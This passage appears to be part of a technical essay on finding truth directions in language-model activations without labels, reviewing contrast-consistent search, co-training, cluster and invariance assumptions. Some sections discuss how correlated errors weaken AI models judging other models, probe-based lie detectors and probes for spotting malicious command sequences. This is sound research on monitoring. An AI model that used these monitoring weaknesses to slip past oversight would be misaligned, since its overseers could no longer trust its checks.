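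In newer work, Gorbett and colleagues took the half of the statements on which each of 15 models' outputs was most confident, and measured how much better a probe ranked those statements than the output did. The median advantage was 0.18 in AUROC on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and between 0.01 and 0.05 on film reviews, passage questions and entailment. The larger advantage on TruthfulQA makes sense because confident outputs were wrong 39% of the time there and much less often on the other datasets.

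So a probe can carry information that the output lacks. But this doesn't make the two independent, since the same network computes both from the same question. These probes were also trained on labels, which an unsupervised method doesn't have.

### Different models make the same mistakes

Separate models are the most promising candidates for independent views, because no activation in one model enters the computation of another. But they still share training text, and the same questions are hard for them. Since 2025, several groups have measured the resulting dependence, mostly because developers now use language models to check the output of other models.

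Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, took multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, covering 71 and 349 models. When two models were both wrong, they counted how often both had picked the same option. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how one sentence relates to another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Gorbett and colleagues looked only at false statements, so every error was accepting a false statement as true. This fixes the label, so any correlation they find directly violates conditional independence.

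| Source | Measure | Observed | If errors were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, 71 models | Same wrong option when both err | 60% | 33% |
| Kim and colleagues, 349 models | Same wrong option when both err | 42% | 13% |
| Kohli | Items out of 1,000 that all nine models get wrong | 51 | fewer than 1 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, outputs | Error correlation on false statements | 0.25 | 0 |
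| Gorbett and colleagues, probes | Error correlation on false statements | 0.28 | 0 |

Kohli's judges had an average error correlation of 0.39. By a standard formula from survey statistics, nine judges with that correlation carry as much information as $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.39) \approx 2.2$ independent ones. Their majority vote was right on 72% of items. If the judges had the same individual error rates but made their errors independently, the vote would have been right on about 94%.

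Part of this could be harmless, since some items are hard for everyone. Kohli sorted the items by how much people disagreed about them, and difficulty in this sense explained only 7% of the shortfall, or 14% with a finer sorting. A more serious worry is that, on ambiguous sentences, some of the shared "errors" may just be readings that most of the 100 people did not choose.

Models' mistakes also become less independent as the models improve. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their mistakes, even when they come from different companies and have different architectures. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same with a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and those that got a question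 wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

Pairwise correlations between models can understate how often all of them fail at once. In a study of 67 models, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that they did so by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3 on open-ended maths, code and science questions.

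One might still hope that activations are more independent than answers, since two models could reach the same wrong answer by different routes. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with probes that use the direction from the average false activation to the average true one. If two readers accept false statements at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$, then both accept the same false statement with probability

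$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The first term is the rate of shared errors we would expect if errors were independent, and the second is the excess. The researchers set the cut-offs so that outputs and probes called equally many statements true. The terms averaged 9.3% and 4.0% for outputs, and 5.4% and 3.7% for probes. So probes share fewer errors almost entirely because they make fewer errors, rather than because they are more independent. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between probes from 0.36 to 0.26, still well above zero. CCS probes did worse. A pair of them accepted the same false statement 17% of the time when both models had been post-trained, and 24% when neither had.

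Two models with no training text in common would still share a misconception if both sets of text repeat it. This is the most important cause of dependence for truth because, as well as adding noise, it gives the views something other than truth to agree on.

### Three views of the same belief

A small example shows how badly this can go. Suppose that what people believe matches the truth for 80% of statements. We have three views, each of which reports the belief correctly 95% of the time, and their reporting errors are independent. A view is right about truth if the belief is right and the view reports it, or if both go wrong and the errors cancel:

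$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.77$$

If the views were independent given truth, two of them would both be right with probability $0.77^2 = 0.5929$. In fact the probability is

$$0.8 \times 0.95^2 + 0.2 \times 0.05^2 = 0.7225$$

Now suppose that someone without labels wants to know how accurate the views are. There is a standard way to find out from three views. Write each view's answer as $V_i = +1$ for "true" and $-1$ for "false", and let $c_i = 2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1$. If the views are independent given truth, and each is equally accurate on true and false statements, then the average of $V_iV_j$ is $c_ic_j$, and so

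$$c_1^2 = \frac{E[V_1V_2]\;E[V_1V_3]}{E[V_2V_3]}$$

Every term on the right-hand side can be computed from unlabelled data. In the example, two views agree when both match the belief or both differ from it, which happens with probability $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905$. Each average is the probability of agreement minus the probability of disagreement, $0.905 - 0.095 = 0.81$. This gives $c_1^2 = 0.81$, so $c_1 = 0.9$. (The other root, $-0.9$, reflects the same sign ambiguity as before.) The estimated accuracy is therefore 95%, but the real accuracy is 77%.

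The arithmetic has correctly measured how well each view reflects the belief, because the views are independent given the belief. More data won't expose the mistake, since the assumed model fits the data perfectly with "belief" in place of "truth". More views won't expose it either. A majority vote of the three is right about truth 79.6% of the time, and a vote of a thousand would be right 80% of the time.

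The errors in this example have a correlation of 0.73, much higher than anyone has measured between typical models. But a weaker correlation also distorts the estimate. If three views with 77% accuracy had an error correlation of 0.28, like the probes of Gorbett and colleagues, the same formula would estimate their accuracy at 85%.

The usual tool for this, the Dawid–Skene estimator, allows different error rates on true and false statements but relies on the same independence assumption. Gorbett and colleagues tested it on real models. Two models can't both be wrong more often than the more accurate one is wrong, so the lower of their two estimated error rates should be an upper limit on their rate of shared errors. On film reviews, the true rate of shared errors exceeded this limit for 51 of 78 pairs of models. The estimator did better on simple factual statements, where this happened for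 9 of 105 pairs. Kohli found that such methods recover at most 11% of the accuracy that a panel loses to correlated errors, even with access to the correct answers.

Contradictions reveal some shared errors without labels. If two models both accept "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two", they must both be wrong about the same statement. But they may instead both accept the false statement and reject the true one. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no count of unlabelled answers can distinguish this from both being right. Outside the simplest dataset, contradictions accounted for only 5% to 39% of the errors that probes shared. A widespread misconception would usually be among the rest, because absorbing one doesn't make a model contradict itself.

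### Expansion, a weaker condition

Full independence is more than co-training needs. In the graph, it joins every left-hand value in a class to every right-hand value, when all that matters is that each class holds together. Balcan, Blum and Yang (2004), in *Co-Training and Expansion*, turned this into an exact condition. Take only the positive examples, and suppose each view has a set of examples it is confident about. The distribution is $\epsilon$-expanding if, for every choice of the two sets,

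$$P(\text{exactly one view confident}) \ge \epsilon \cdot \min\{P(\text{both confident}),\ P(\text{neither confident})\}$$

Suppose both views are confident about 10% of the positive examples, neither is confident about 88%, and exactly one is confident about 2%. These sets satisfy the condition for $\epsilon$ up to 0.2. On the 2%, the confident view can provide labels for training the other. If that share were zero, co-training could not progress, and neither view would become confident about the 88%.

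The views can depend on each other heavily and still expand. In one example from Balcan and colleagues, the second view is a copy of the first with a single randomly chosen coordinate replaced. In another, each view sorts the examples into clusters, and each cluster in one view is linked to only three in the other. If the views were independent, a tiny confident set could grow to nearly the whole class in one step, but in the clustered example it spreads from cluster to cluster over many rounds. *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms* (Wang and Zhou, 2017) drops the requirement of separate views. It shows that two classifiers trained by different algorithms on the same data can improve each other, provided that they start out better than chance and disagree enough. This might suit a language model, where separate views are hard to find, but two probes that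 already give the same answers cannot improve each other.

The weaker condition requires a strong assumption about the learners, which must never be confident and wrong. This assumption is awkward for truth, since people who hold a popular misconception are both. Balcan and colleagues also looked at what happens when a small share of examples link the two classes. At first the errors do little harm. But once the confident set covers most of the positive class, it starts to spread through the negative class, and accuracy there collapses unless somebody stops the process in time.

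Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, allow for such errors. In their setting a crude teacher labels some of the examples, often wrongly, and a student learns from those labels. Views give way to neighbourhoods, which can be any symmetric notion of similar examples, such as paraphrases. A set $B$ expands to a set $A$ at rate $c$ if every sufficiently large part $U$ of $B$ has neighbours making up more than $c$ times as large a share of $A$:

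$$P(\mathcal N(U) \mid A) > c \cdot P(U \mid B)$$

In practice, the only parts that matter are those that could be the set of the student's mistakes or the set of its correct answers. If the examples the teacher got right expand to the ones it got wrong, and the student usually gives neighbours the same label, then the student can't copy the teacher's mistakes without also getting many of their correctly labelled neighbours wrong. Blum and Mitchell's setting is the special case with $c = 1$.

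Lang and colleagues also measured expansion on language model representations, using the task of telling favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. The teacher only checked whether "incredible" or "horrible" occurred more often, and the student was a linear classifier on embeddings from SentenceBERT, a model that turns a text into a single vector. A paraphrasing model and GPT-4 supplied the neighbours. For unfavourable reviews, the measured expansion was 0.848, and the error fell from 11% for the teacher to 4% for the student. For favourable reviews, the expansion was 0.497, and the error rose from 33% to 35%. These expansion figures may be too high, because finding the worst-expanding set is computationally intractable and the researchers used a heuristic search. They also needed the true labels to know which examples the teacher got wrong.

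Nobody seems to have made this measurement for truth. Sentiment is a favourable case because when the word-counting rule mislabels a review, it still labels some paraphrases of that review correctly. A teacher that has learned the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains will mislabel paraphrases of the myth too. If a misconception's neighbours are all restatements of it, none of them has a correct label, and nothing in the labels corrects the error the student learns from its teacher.

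## Do true and false statements form separate clusters?

Low-density separation requires only a gap between the classes, which a learner can look for in unlabelled data without separate views or paraphrases. For this condition to hold for truth, a language model's activations must have such a gap, with true statements on one side and false statements on the other.

### The cluster assumption

Informally, two points should have the same label if a path between them stays in regions where examples are dense. Rigollet (2007) made this condition exact in *Generalization error bounds in semi-supervised classification under the cluster assumption*. Let $p(x)$ be the density of examples at $x$ and $\eta(x)$ the probability that an example at $x$ has label 1. If $p$ is the height of a landscape and a number $\lambda > 0$ is the water level, then the land above water is the set $\Gamma(\lambda) =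 \{x : p(x) \ge \lambda\}$. The clusters are the separate islands $T_1, T_2, \ldots$ that make up this set.

**Cluster assumption.** The best possible classifier, which outputs 1 exactly when $\eta(x) \ge 1/2$, gives the same answer everywhere on each island.

A learner that knows the islands can then take a majority vote among the labelled examples on each one. Rigollet proves that with $n$ labelled examples, the error on the islands exceeds the lowest possible error by at most

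$$2\sum_j \delta_j\, e^{-n\delta_j^2/2}, \qquad \delta_j = \int_{T_j} |2\eta(x) - 1|\,p(x)\,dx$$

Here $\delta_j$ is large when island $j$ holds many examples and nearly all their labels agree. If two islands each hold half the examples and have no exceptions, both $\delta_j$ are 0.5 and the bound is $2e^{-n/8}$, or 1.3% for 40 labels. Far fewer labels are enough in this case, because one label from an island gives the label of every example in it. With ten random labels, the chance that either island has none is 0.2%.

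If the learner has to find the high-density clusters from $m$ unlabelled examples, the bound gains a term that shrinks as a power of $m$, provided that the clusters are some distance apart and have no infinitely thin parts. Unlabelled data don't help with examples in the low-density regions outside the clusters.

Low-density separation states the same condition in terms of the boundary, which has to pass through a region with few data points. Chapelle and Zien (2005), in *Semi-Supervised Classification by Low Density Separation*, applied the idea to support vector machines, a standard type of classifier. Algorithms of this kind penalise a boundary for cutting through a cluster. The confidence loss in CCS does something similar, since it is small only when few pairs score near the cut-off. This may be why it contributes so much more to accuracy than the consistency loss.

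### A gap can follow the wrong property

The cluster assumption connects the density of examples to their labels, so checking it requires labels. Suppose a dataset contains statements about arithmetic and geography, half of them true in each subject, and the activations form one cluster per subject. Without labels, these clusters look the same as one cluster of true statements and one of false statements. But assigning each cluster its majority label will be right only about half the time, however many labels are used.

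If the gap between clusters partly follows truth, the mismatch is harder to notice. When one cluster is 80% true and the other 80% false, a majority vote in each cluster classifies 80% of statements correctly. The labels that disagree with the vote look like ordinary noise, although a boundary through the middle of each cluster might explain all of them.

The clusters also depend on the density threshold $\lambda$. At a low threshold, all statements may fall in one cluster. As the threshold rises, that cluster might split by language, then by topic, and only then by truth, if at all. Rigollet leaves the choice of $\lambda$ to the user and notes that any choice based on data has to use labels. Someone training a probe without labels therefore has no principled way to choose which split to stop at.

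### How much data does it take to see a gap?

Singh, Nowak and Zhu (2008), in *Unlabeled data*, worked out when a gap is wide enough to be useful. They consider examples in a $d$-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. Among $m$ scattered examples, neighbours are roughly $m^{-1/d}$ apart, and a learner can't distinguish a gap narrower than this from the ordinary spaces between examples. More precisely, the width $\gamma$ of the gap has to satisfy

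$$\gamma > C_0\left(\frac{m}{(\log m)^2}\right)^{-1/d}$$

where $C_0$ grows with the square root of $d$. With probability above $1 - 1/m$, the learner can then tell whether two points belong to the same cluster, as long as neither lies too close to an edge.

Unlabelled data help when the gap between clusters is narrower than the spacing of the labelled examples but wider than the spacing of the unlabelled ones. In three dimensions, ignoring constants and logarithms, 20 labelled examples are about 0.37 apart and 10,000 unlabelled ones about 0.05. The unlabelled examples would therefore reveal a gap of 0.2, which the labelled ones are too far apart to detect. If the gap were 0.5, the labelled examples would be enough on their own.

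GPT-J's activations have 4,096 dimensions. Even with a trillion examples, the spacing $m^{-1/d}$ would be 0.993, almost the full side of the cube. The theorem is therefore useful in practice only after someone reduces the activations to a few directions. Without labels, the usual method is to keep the directions with the most variance. If truth isn't among them, the reduction removes the gap between true and false statements.

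Singh and colleagues also allow clusters to overlap, because a learner can detect the overlap from a jump in density. This requires clusters with sharp edges, but the density of activations more likely falls gradually.

### Searching for a direction with two humps

Burns and colleagues looked for a gap directly. Contrast PCA picks the direction with the most variance, but variance depends on scale. A network can stretch one direction of its activations and shrink it again at the next layer without changing its behaviour. They therefore tried a method that ignores scale, which they call bimodal salience search. For each contrast pair, let $c_i$ be the difference between the two mean-subtracted activations. The method looks for the direction $\theta$ that minimises

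$$L(\theta) = \frac{\text{Var}(\theta^Tc_i \mid \theta^Tc_i < 0) + \text{Var}(\theta^Tc_i \mid \theta^Tc_i \ge 0)}{\text{Var}(\theta^Tc_i)}$$

The loss is low when the scores on each side of zero are close together and the two sides are far apart. It is about 0.73 if the scores form a single bell curve around zero, and 0.12 if they form two humps at $+2$ and $-2$, each with a standard deviation of 0.5.

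Bimodal search averaged 70.2% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for contrast PCA and 71.2% for CCS. It reached 63.6% on RoBERTa, 77.9% on DeBERTa, 61.9% on GPT-J, 67.4% on T5 and 80.0% on UnifiedQA. The methods differed most on T0, which the averages leave out. Bimodal search reached 79.0% there and contrast PCA only 65.3%, so on T0 the direction with the clearest gap was evidently not the one with the most variance.

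Burns and colleagues take these results as a sign that true and false examples are often well clustered. This seems too strong as a description of the average result. Two groups that match truth only 70% of the time are not a cluster of true answers and a cluster of false ones. Random probes averaged 64% in tests by Fry and colleagues, which used fewer models and datasets.

A gap between clusters in the training data is also weak evidence, because with enough dimensions some direction will always show one. By the counting argument used for CCS, and with the same caveats, we can divide the training questions into any two groups and normally find a direction that gives every question in one group the same score and every question in the other a different score. The variance within each group is then zero, and so is the loss, so any division can reach the minimum as long as neither group is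 empty. The useful evidence is how well the direction separates new questions.

### Linear separation is not the same as a gap

The best-known evidence that models separate true statements from false ones comes from short factual sentences. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used probes, causal experiments and plots of activations. They concluded that sufficiently large models represent the truth of such statements linearly, and traced this representation to particular hidden states. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, found similar results in a newer model, Llama 3 8B. Their linear classifiers, trained on sentences about which language a person speaks, were more than 95% accurate at all the middle and late layers.

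A supervised probe can separate true statements from false ones accurately even when there is no gap between them. If activations formed a single bell curve along some direction, with every true statement to the right of the centre and every false one to the left, a probe trained with labels would make no mistakes. A learner without labels would have no gap to help it find the correct boundary, which would run through the densest part of the curve.

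A probe has to be very accurate before a gap between true and false statements is likely. If the two are equally common and each form a bell curve of the same width along the probe's direction, the combined curve has a dip in the middle only when the best cut-off classifies more than 84% of statements correctly. At 95% accuracy, the density at the cut-off is still about half the peak height. At 99%, it is about 13% of the peak height.

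The supervised probes of Burns and colleagues averaged 83.7% accuracy, which would leave no dip between true and false statements if each group formed a bell curve. Real activations need not form bell curves, and the average mixes models and datasets with very different accuracies. Still, a clear gap probably appears only on the easiest tasks.

### How training can produce a truth direction

A language model learns to predict text, so it is not obvious why it should separate true statements from false ones. Ravfogel and colleagues propose that separating them helps prediction because false statements tend to occur together. A text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to also say that the Earth is flat, so a model that detects the first falsehood can better predict the second.

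Their evidence from real text is fairly weak. In 2,913 news articles, annotators had marked about 2% of events as certainly false. Two events from the same article were both marked false about twice as often as they would be if the false events were spread at random (0.09% of pairs against 0.044%). But such labels record whether, according to the text, an event happened. If an article accurately reported that a meeting did not take place, the meeting would be marked false, so the clustering may have little to do with unreliable articles.

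The experiments are more convincing. Ravfogel and colleagues generated sequences of four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, as in "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". With probability $\rho$ both attributes were correct, and otherwise both were random. When there are many possible attributes, a model that can tell which kind of sequence it is reading saves

$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

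bits in predicting the last token. This is a full bit if half the sequences are true, but only 0.08 bits if 99% are.

Even that small incentive was enough for a linear classifier to eventually separate true sequences from false ones. With $\rho = 0.99$, 512 subjects and a single attention layer, the model memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches. At that stage it predicted the correct attribute even when the sequence began with a false statement. The separation appeared abruptly, and only after about 7,500 batches. At about the same time, the model became less confident in the memorised answer after a false statement.

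A simplified version of the model shows how the separation works. The attention layer adds up a contribution from each token. "France" contributes its memorised answer and subtracts itself, giving Paris − France. The next token contributes the subject it belongs to and subtracts itself, so "Paris" gives France − Paris. For a true statement, the sum is zero. With "Rome" in place of "Paris", the second contribution is Italy − Rome, and the total is

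$$\text{Paris} - \text{France} + \text{Italy} - \text{Rome}$$

which does not cancel. False statements therefore leave a longer vector than true ones.

No straight boundary can separate true and false statements at this point, because the leftovers of different false statements point in different directions. The model then rescales every vector to the same length. True statements have less left over, so the other parts of their vectors grow more, and a linear probe can detect that difference. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that in this model the separation exists only after the rescaling. In the version with learned embeddings, a classifier likewise did no better than always guessing the more common class until after the rescaling.

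Small transformers of 2 to 9 layers, trained on ordinary sentences about one type of fact at a time, also ended up separating true from false almost perfectly in their final layer. Llama 3 8B's behavior fits the hypothesis. It gave the correct answer about 4.6 times as much probability after two true sentences as after two false ones. Adding the difference between the average true and average false activations at layer 11 tended to raise the probability of the correct answer after false sentences.

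Ravfogel and colleagues regard their mechanism as one of several possible origins of truth directions. In their data, the true attribute is the one that occurs most often with a subject. If the mechanism is roughly right, a misconception that most of the training text repeats would therefore end up on the "true" side, and finding the gap would not reveal the mistake.

### Where the gap disappears

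Burns and colleagues say their method, CCS, requires a model that can judge whether the text is true and does so while reading. They say it is unclear when both conditions hold. A model that can't answer a question can't separate the right answer from the wrong one, so we should expect the clusters to blur as questions get harder. This would also explain why CCS transfers so well from Amazon reviews to other tasks. Burns and colleagues suspect that the difference between right and wrong answers is especially large on easy tasks.

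Results also depend on the layer and token from which the activations are taken. On T5 and UnifiedQA, CCS did better in the middle of the network than at the end. With Llama-2-7b, contrast PCA found truth at the answer word but missed it on three datasets one token later. Where a small model encodes truth can also differ between training runs. In Ravfogel and colleagues' experiments, some multi-layer models encoded truth at the attribute and copied it to the next subject, while others encoded it only at the next subject.

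Mixing datasets creates new gaps. In the toy model of contrast pairs, mean subtraction removes the ending because every pair has the same two endings. Now pool a dataset that uses "Yes" and "No" with one that uses "Positive" and "Negative". If $e_d$ is the part of the activation for the endings in dataset $d$, and $\bar e$ is its average over all pairs, the difference within a pair becomes

$$2(e_d - \bar e) + 2(s_i - \bar s)\,t$$

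The first term is the same for every question in a dataset, so the pairs cluster by dataset. Burns and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the mean separately for each dataset and prompt wording. When they search several datasets at once for a direction with two humps, they average the losses instead of pooling the data. These precautions are sensible and require no truth labels, but somebody has to know which divisions in the data to remove. A later section describes what happens when a random word in the text creates the division. Negation can also move the boundary, as the next section explains.

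### Unbalanced answers

Each contrast pair contains one true text and one false text. Burns and colleagues used the correct labels to balance every dataset, so that the true text was the "Yes" version in half the pairs and the "No" version in the other half.

In the toy model, as the first section showed, an imbalance shifts the differences of the more common class towards zero. Noise can then easily push them across the cut-off. An imbalance also reduces the variance that truth contributes, which is proportional to $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of questions with the answer "Yes". If the noise along the truth direction has a standard deviation of 1 and truth has length 1, a probe that has found exactly the right direction performs as follows:

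| Share of "Yes" answers | Accuracy | Variance due to truth, compared with a balanced set |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 100% |
| 70% | 92% | 84% |
| 80% | 83% | 64% |
| 90% | 69% | 36% |

In the last row, answering "Yes" to everything would be right 90% of the time.

Real data show a similar pattern. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* describes experiments that repeat part of the 2022 study with unbalanced training sets. CCS became considerably worse once the split reached 20/80 on IMDB film reviews and 10/90 on RTE, where the task is to decide whether one text implies another. On IMDB, AUROC fell along with accuracy. A shifted cut-off can't lower AUROC, so the probe's direction must also have become worse, as we would expect if truth accounts for less of the variance. CCS held up surprisingly well on some datasets.

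If every question has two candidate answers and exactly one is correct, putting them in random order ensures balance without labels, because the first answer is then correct half the time. The experimenters are therefore not quite right to conclude that nobody can ensure balance without labels, and that CCS is not truly unsupervised for that reason. For yes-no questions, one could negate a random half of them, but that works only if the model represents negated statements in the same way as plain ones, which is doubtful.

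In the extreme cases that Canavan and colleagues tested, contrast PCA performed worse when trained only on correct maths solutions, but not when trained only on incorrect ones. CCS showed the same odd pattern.

One possible explanation is that some mistakes are more obvious than others. Suppose the wrongness of solution $i$ appears in the activations with strength $k_i$. Mean subtraction removes only the average strength $\bar k$, so a difference of $-2(k_i - \bar k)\,t$ remains. A probe could find the truth direction $t$ from this variation alone, even with no correct solutions in the training set. Correct solutions may vary less. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

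The same researchers also tried a task closer to real monitoring, in which a probe has to distinguish safe sequences of ten computer commands from ones that download and run dummy malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. A probe trained instead on labelled comparisons of numbers ("larger than") couldn't be affected by this imbalance. It reached 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B, but only 0.67 with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, which is less than CCS achieved with balanced data (0.75).

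These figures may overstate how well the probes detect malice. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and none of the malicious ones, so a probe could do fairly well by detecting the weaker model's style.

### Questions without an answer

The two-cluster assumption does not account for statements that are neither true nor false. If a dataset contains many of them, they should fill the gap between the clusters. A method that avoids dense regions will then tend to put its boundary on one side of this middle group, and so classify the whole group as true or as false.

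CCS also explicitly rewards confidence. Suppose a probe gives both halves of a contrast pair a probability of 0.5, which is reasonable for a question with no answer. The pair has no consistency loss and a confidence loss of $0.5^2 = 0.25$. If the probe gives 0.9 and 0.1 instead, the consistency loss is still zero, but the confidence loss drops to 0.01. The probe therefore gets a lower loss by arbitrarily favoring one half than by giving both 0.5.

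Canavan and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 70B by mixing solutions to grade-school maths problems with political claims, such as that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental. They rewrote the claims so that none had an objectively correct label. A good method should give correct solutions high scores, incorrect ones low scores, and political claims scores in between. They measured this with

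$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac12\text{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12\text{Var}(G) + \tfrac12\text{Var}(P) + \tfrac14(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}$$

where $G$ stands for the scores on maths, $P$ for those on politics, and $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$ are their averages. The measure approaches 1 if all political claims get the average maths score, and equals 0.5 if the two sets of scores have the same distribution.

Every method without labels for this task stayed below 0.6, including some with an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths problems. Their scores were about as confident on political opinions as on arithmetic. If the averages are equal, a value below 0.6 means that scores on politics vary at least two-thirds as much as scores on maths.

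But a low value can also have a different cause. If the maths scores have a variance of 4, the political scores a variance of 0.25, and the averages are 4 apart, relative confidence is only 0.33, although the method barely distinguishes one political claim from another. This is roughly what happened with CCS, which separated the examples by dataset. Few-shot prompting with the model's own labels failed in the other way, ranking the maths solutions well but being overconfident about politics. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture is unrealistic and that the two kinds of text differ so much that some methods could easily separate them by source.

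A supervised probe handled the same mixture well after training on correct labels for the maths and a target of 0.5 for every political claim. So the activations contain information that separates statements without an answer from true and false ones, but finding it in this experiment required labels, including labels for which claims had no answer.

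## Does truth survive rewording and negation?

The cluster assumption concerns only where examples lie. Invariance uses something we know about truth itself. In symbols, a truth probe $f$ that outputs 1 for "true" and 0 for "false" should satisfy

$$f(r(x)) = f(x), \qquad f(\neg x) = 1 - f(x)$$

for every statement $x$ and every change $r$ that preserves its meaning, such as a paraphrase, a translation or a different instruction in front of it. Checking this takes somebody who can reword and negate sentences, but no labels.

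### What the requirement excludes

If $n$ propositions are each worded in $k$ ways, there are $2^{nk}$ ways to label the texts true or false, but only $2^n$ if all wordings of a proposition must get the same label. The number falls from 4,096 to 8 for three propositions in four wordings, and from $2^{5400}$ to $2^{600}$ for a CCS training set of 600 questions in nine wordings. One free choice per proposition remains, because rewording never connects one proposition to another. Adding the negation of every proposition doubles the number of texts but adds no choices if each negation must get the opposite label.

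Rewording and negation are more useful for ruling out properties that could produce these labellings. Of the eight properties in the earlier table, rewording rules out "has fewer than six words", and it rules out "contains a digit" once one wording spells the number out. Negation rules out constant answers and "mentions humans", which applies equally to a statement and its negation. Truth, its exact opposite and popular belief pass both tests.

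Real datasets contain surface features of this kind. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) reports that truthful answers in TruthfulQA are longer and more hedged than false ones, and that a classifier using this difference in style reached an AUROC of 0.731. Rewriting every answer in both a blunt and a hedged version would exclude this feature. Paraphrases that all kept the hedging would not, because invariance excludes only features that vary across the rewordings.

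Any property that depends only on a sentence's meaning survives rewording. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, give "true and commonly believed" and "believed by most people" as examples of such properties, and argue that logical coherence can't exclude either one. I think this is right only for the second. The myth that humans use a tenth of their brains is false, and its negation is true but not commonly believed, so neither is "true and commonly believed". That property therefore fails to reverse under negation if the data contain even one common misconception. "Believed by most people" does reverse, because people who accept the myth reject its negation.

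To exclude belief, we need a transformation that changes belief but not truth. One candidate is to have the model play a character who is wrong about the world. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing such characters, such as a conspiracy theorist, and ran eight existing probes on them. Many of the probes failed, particularly when they had to tell correct from incorrect answers given by the same character.

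Even a probe that passes this test could be tracking popular belief, since a conspiracy theorist's opinions don't change what most people think. Ruling out popular belief would require a transformation that changes the majority's opinion, such as setting the same statement in another period. The continents were moving in 1900 just as they are today, but few people believed it then.

### Paraphrases in the objective

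EleutherAI's experiments with "Alice" and "Bob" tested a method called VINC-S, which builds paraphrase invariance into contrast PCA. (The letters stand for variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision.) The researchers write each statement in $k$ wordings, and its negation in $k$ wordings too. Let $X_i^+$ and $X_i^-$ hold the activations for statement $i$ and its negation, and let $\bar X^+$ and $\bar X^-$ hold the averages over wordings, with one row per statement. VINC-S looks for the vector $w$ of length one that maximises $w^TAw$, where

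$$A = \alpha A_{\text{var}} + \beta A_{\text{inv}} + \gamma A_{\text{neg}} + \sigma A_{\text{sup}}$$

$$A_{\text{var}} = \text{Cov}(\bar X^+) + \text{Cov}(\bar X^-)$$

$$A_{\text{inv}} = -\frac1n\sum_i\left[\text{Cov}(X_i^+) + \text{Cov}(X_i^-)\right]$$

$$A_{\text{neg}} = -\text{Cov}(\bar X^+, \bar X^-) - \text{Cov}(\bar X^-, \bar X^+)$$

The first term rewards directions along which statements differ widely. The second penalises differences between wordings of the same statement, and the third rewards opposite scores for a statement and its negation. The optional last term uses labels to reward distance between the average activations of true and false statements. With $\alpha = \gamma$ and the other weights at zero, the objective is contrast PCA on the averaged activations.

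At the maximum, the derivative of $w^TAw - \lambda(w^Tw - 1)$ is zero, which gives $Aw = \lambda w$. So $w$ is an eigenvector of $A$, and since $w^TAw = \lambda$, the maximum is at the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. A computer can find it directly, without the random starts that CCS needs. But $-w$ gives the same value as $w$, so the sign ambiguity remains.

Here is how the invariance term can change the outcome. Suppose the two directions below are the only candidates:

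| Direction | Variance | Negation | Invariance | Total without invariance | Total with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 8 | 8 | −1 | 16 | 15 |
| Writing style | 14 | 4 | −6 | 18 | 12 |

Contrast PCA finds the direction for writing style, but with the invariance term added at $\beta = 1$, it finds the direction for truth instead. The invariance term can't be used alone, because a direction along which nothing varies is perfectly invariant. The CCS consistency loss has the same weakness.

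The gains were small. On the 12 Alice-and-Bob tasks, the best settings, all of which left out the negation term, had an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.611 for contrast PCA. The direction from the average false to the average true activation, which requires labels, scored 0.63. EleutherAI judges that paraphrase invariance "might be slightly useful" and calls the empirical side of the project largely unsuccessful.

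Two design choices may have limited how much the invariance term could add. Before training, the researchers erased linear information about which paraphrase an activation came from. They also averaged every probe's scores over paraphrases at test time, which already gave contrast PCA some of the benefit of invariance. EleutherAI still thinks the idea is worth trying again, because more capable models are more likely to treat paraphrases alike.

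### The wording of the prompt matters

An unsupervised method that finds truth should find it under any reasonable prompt. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on TruthfulQA with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The default prompt gave a question and an answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. A "literal" version first told the model to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths. A "professor" version attributed the same instructions to a Professor Smith. The researchers borrowed this text from earlier work, so they didn't design it to make the method fail.

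Accuracy was poor with the default prompt and better with the other two, especially for contrast PCA and k-means, which divides the data into two clusters. In a plot of the activations, true and false clusters were not visible under the default prompt and were somewhat clearer under the others. The differences between prompts were less systematic in two smaller models, one of which, T5, mostly stayed at chance.

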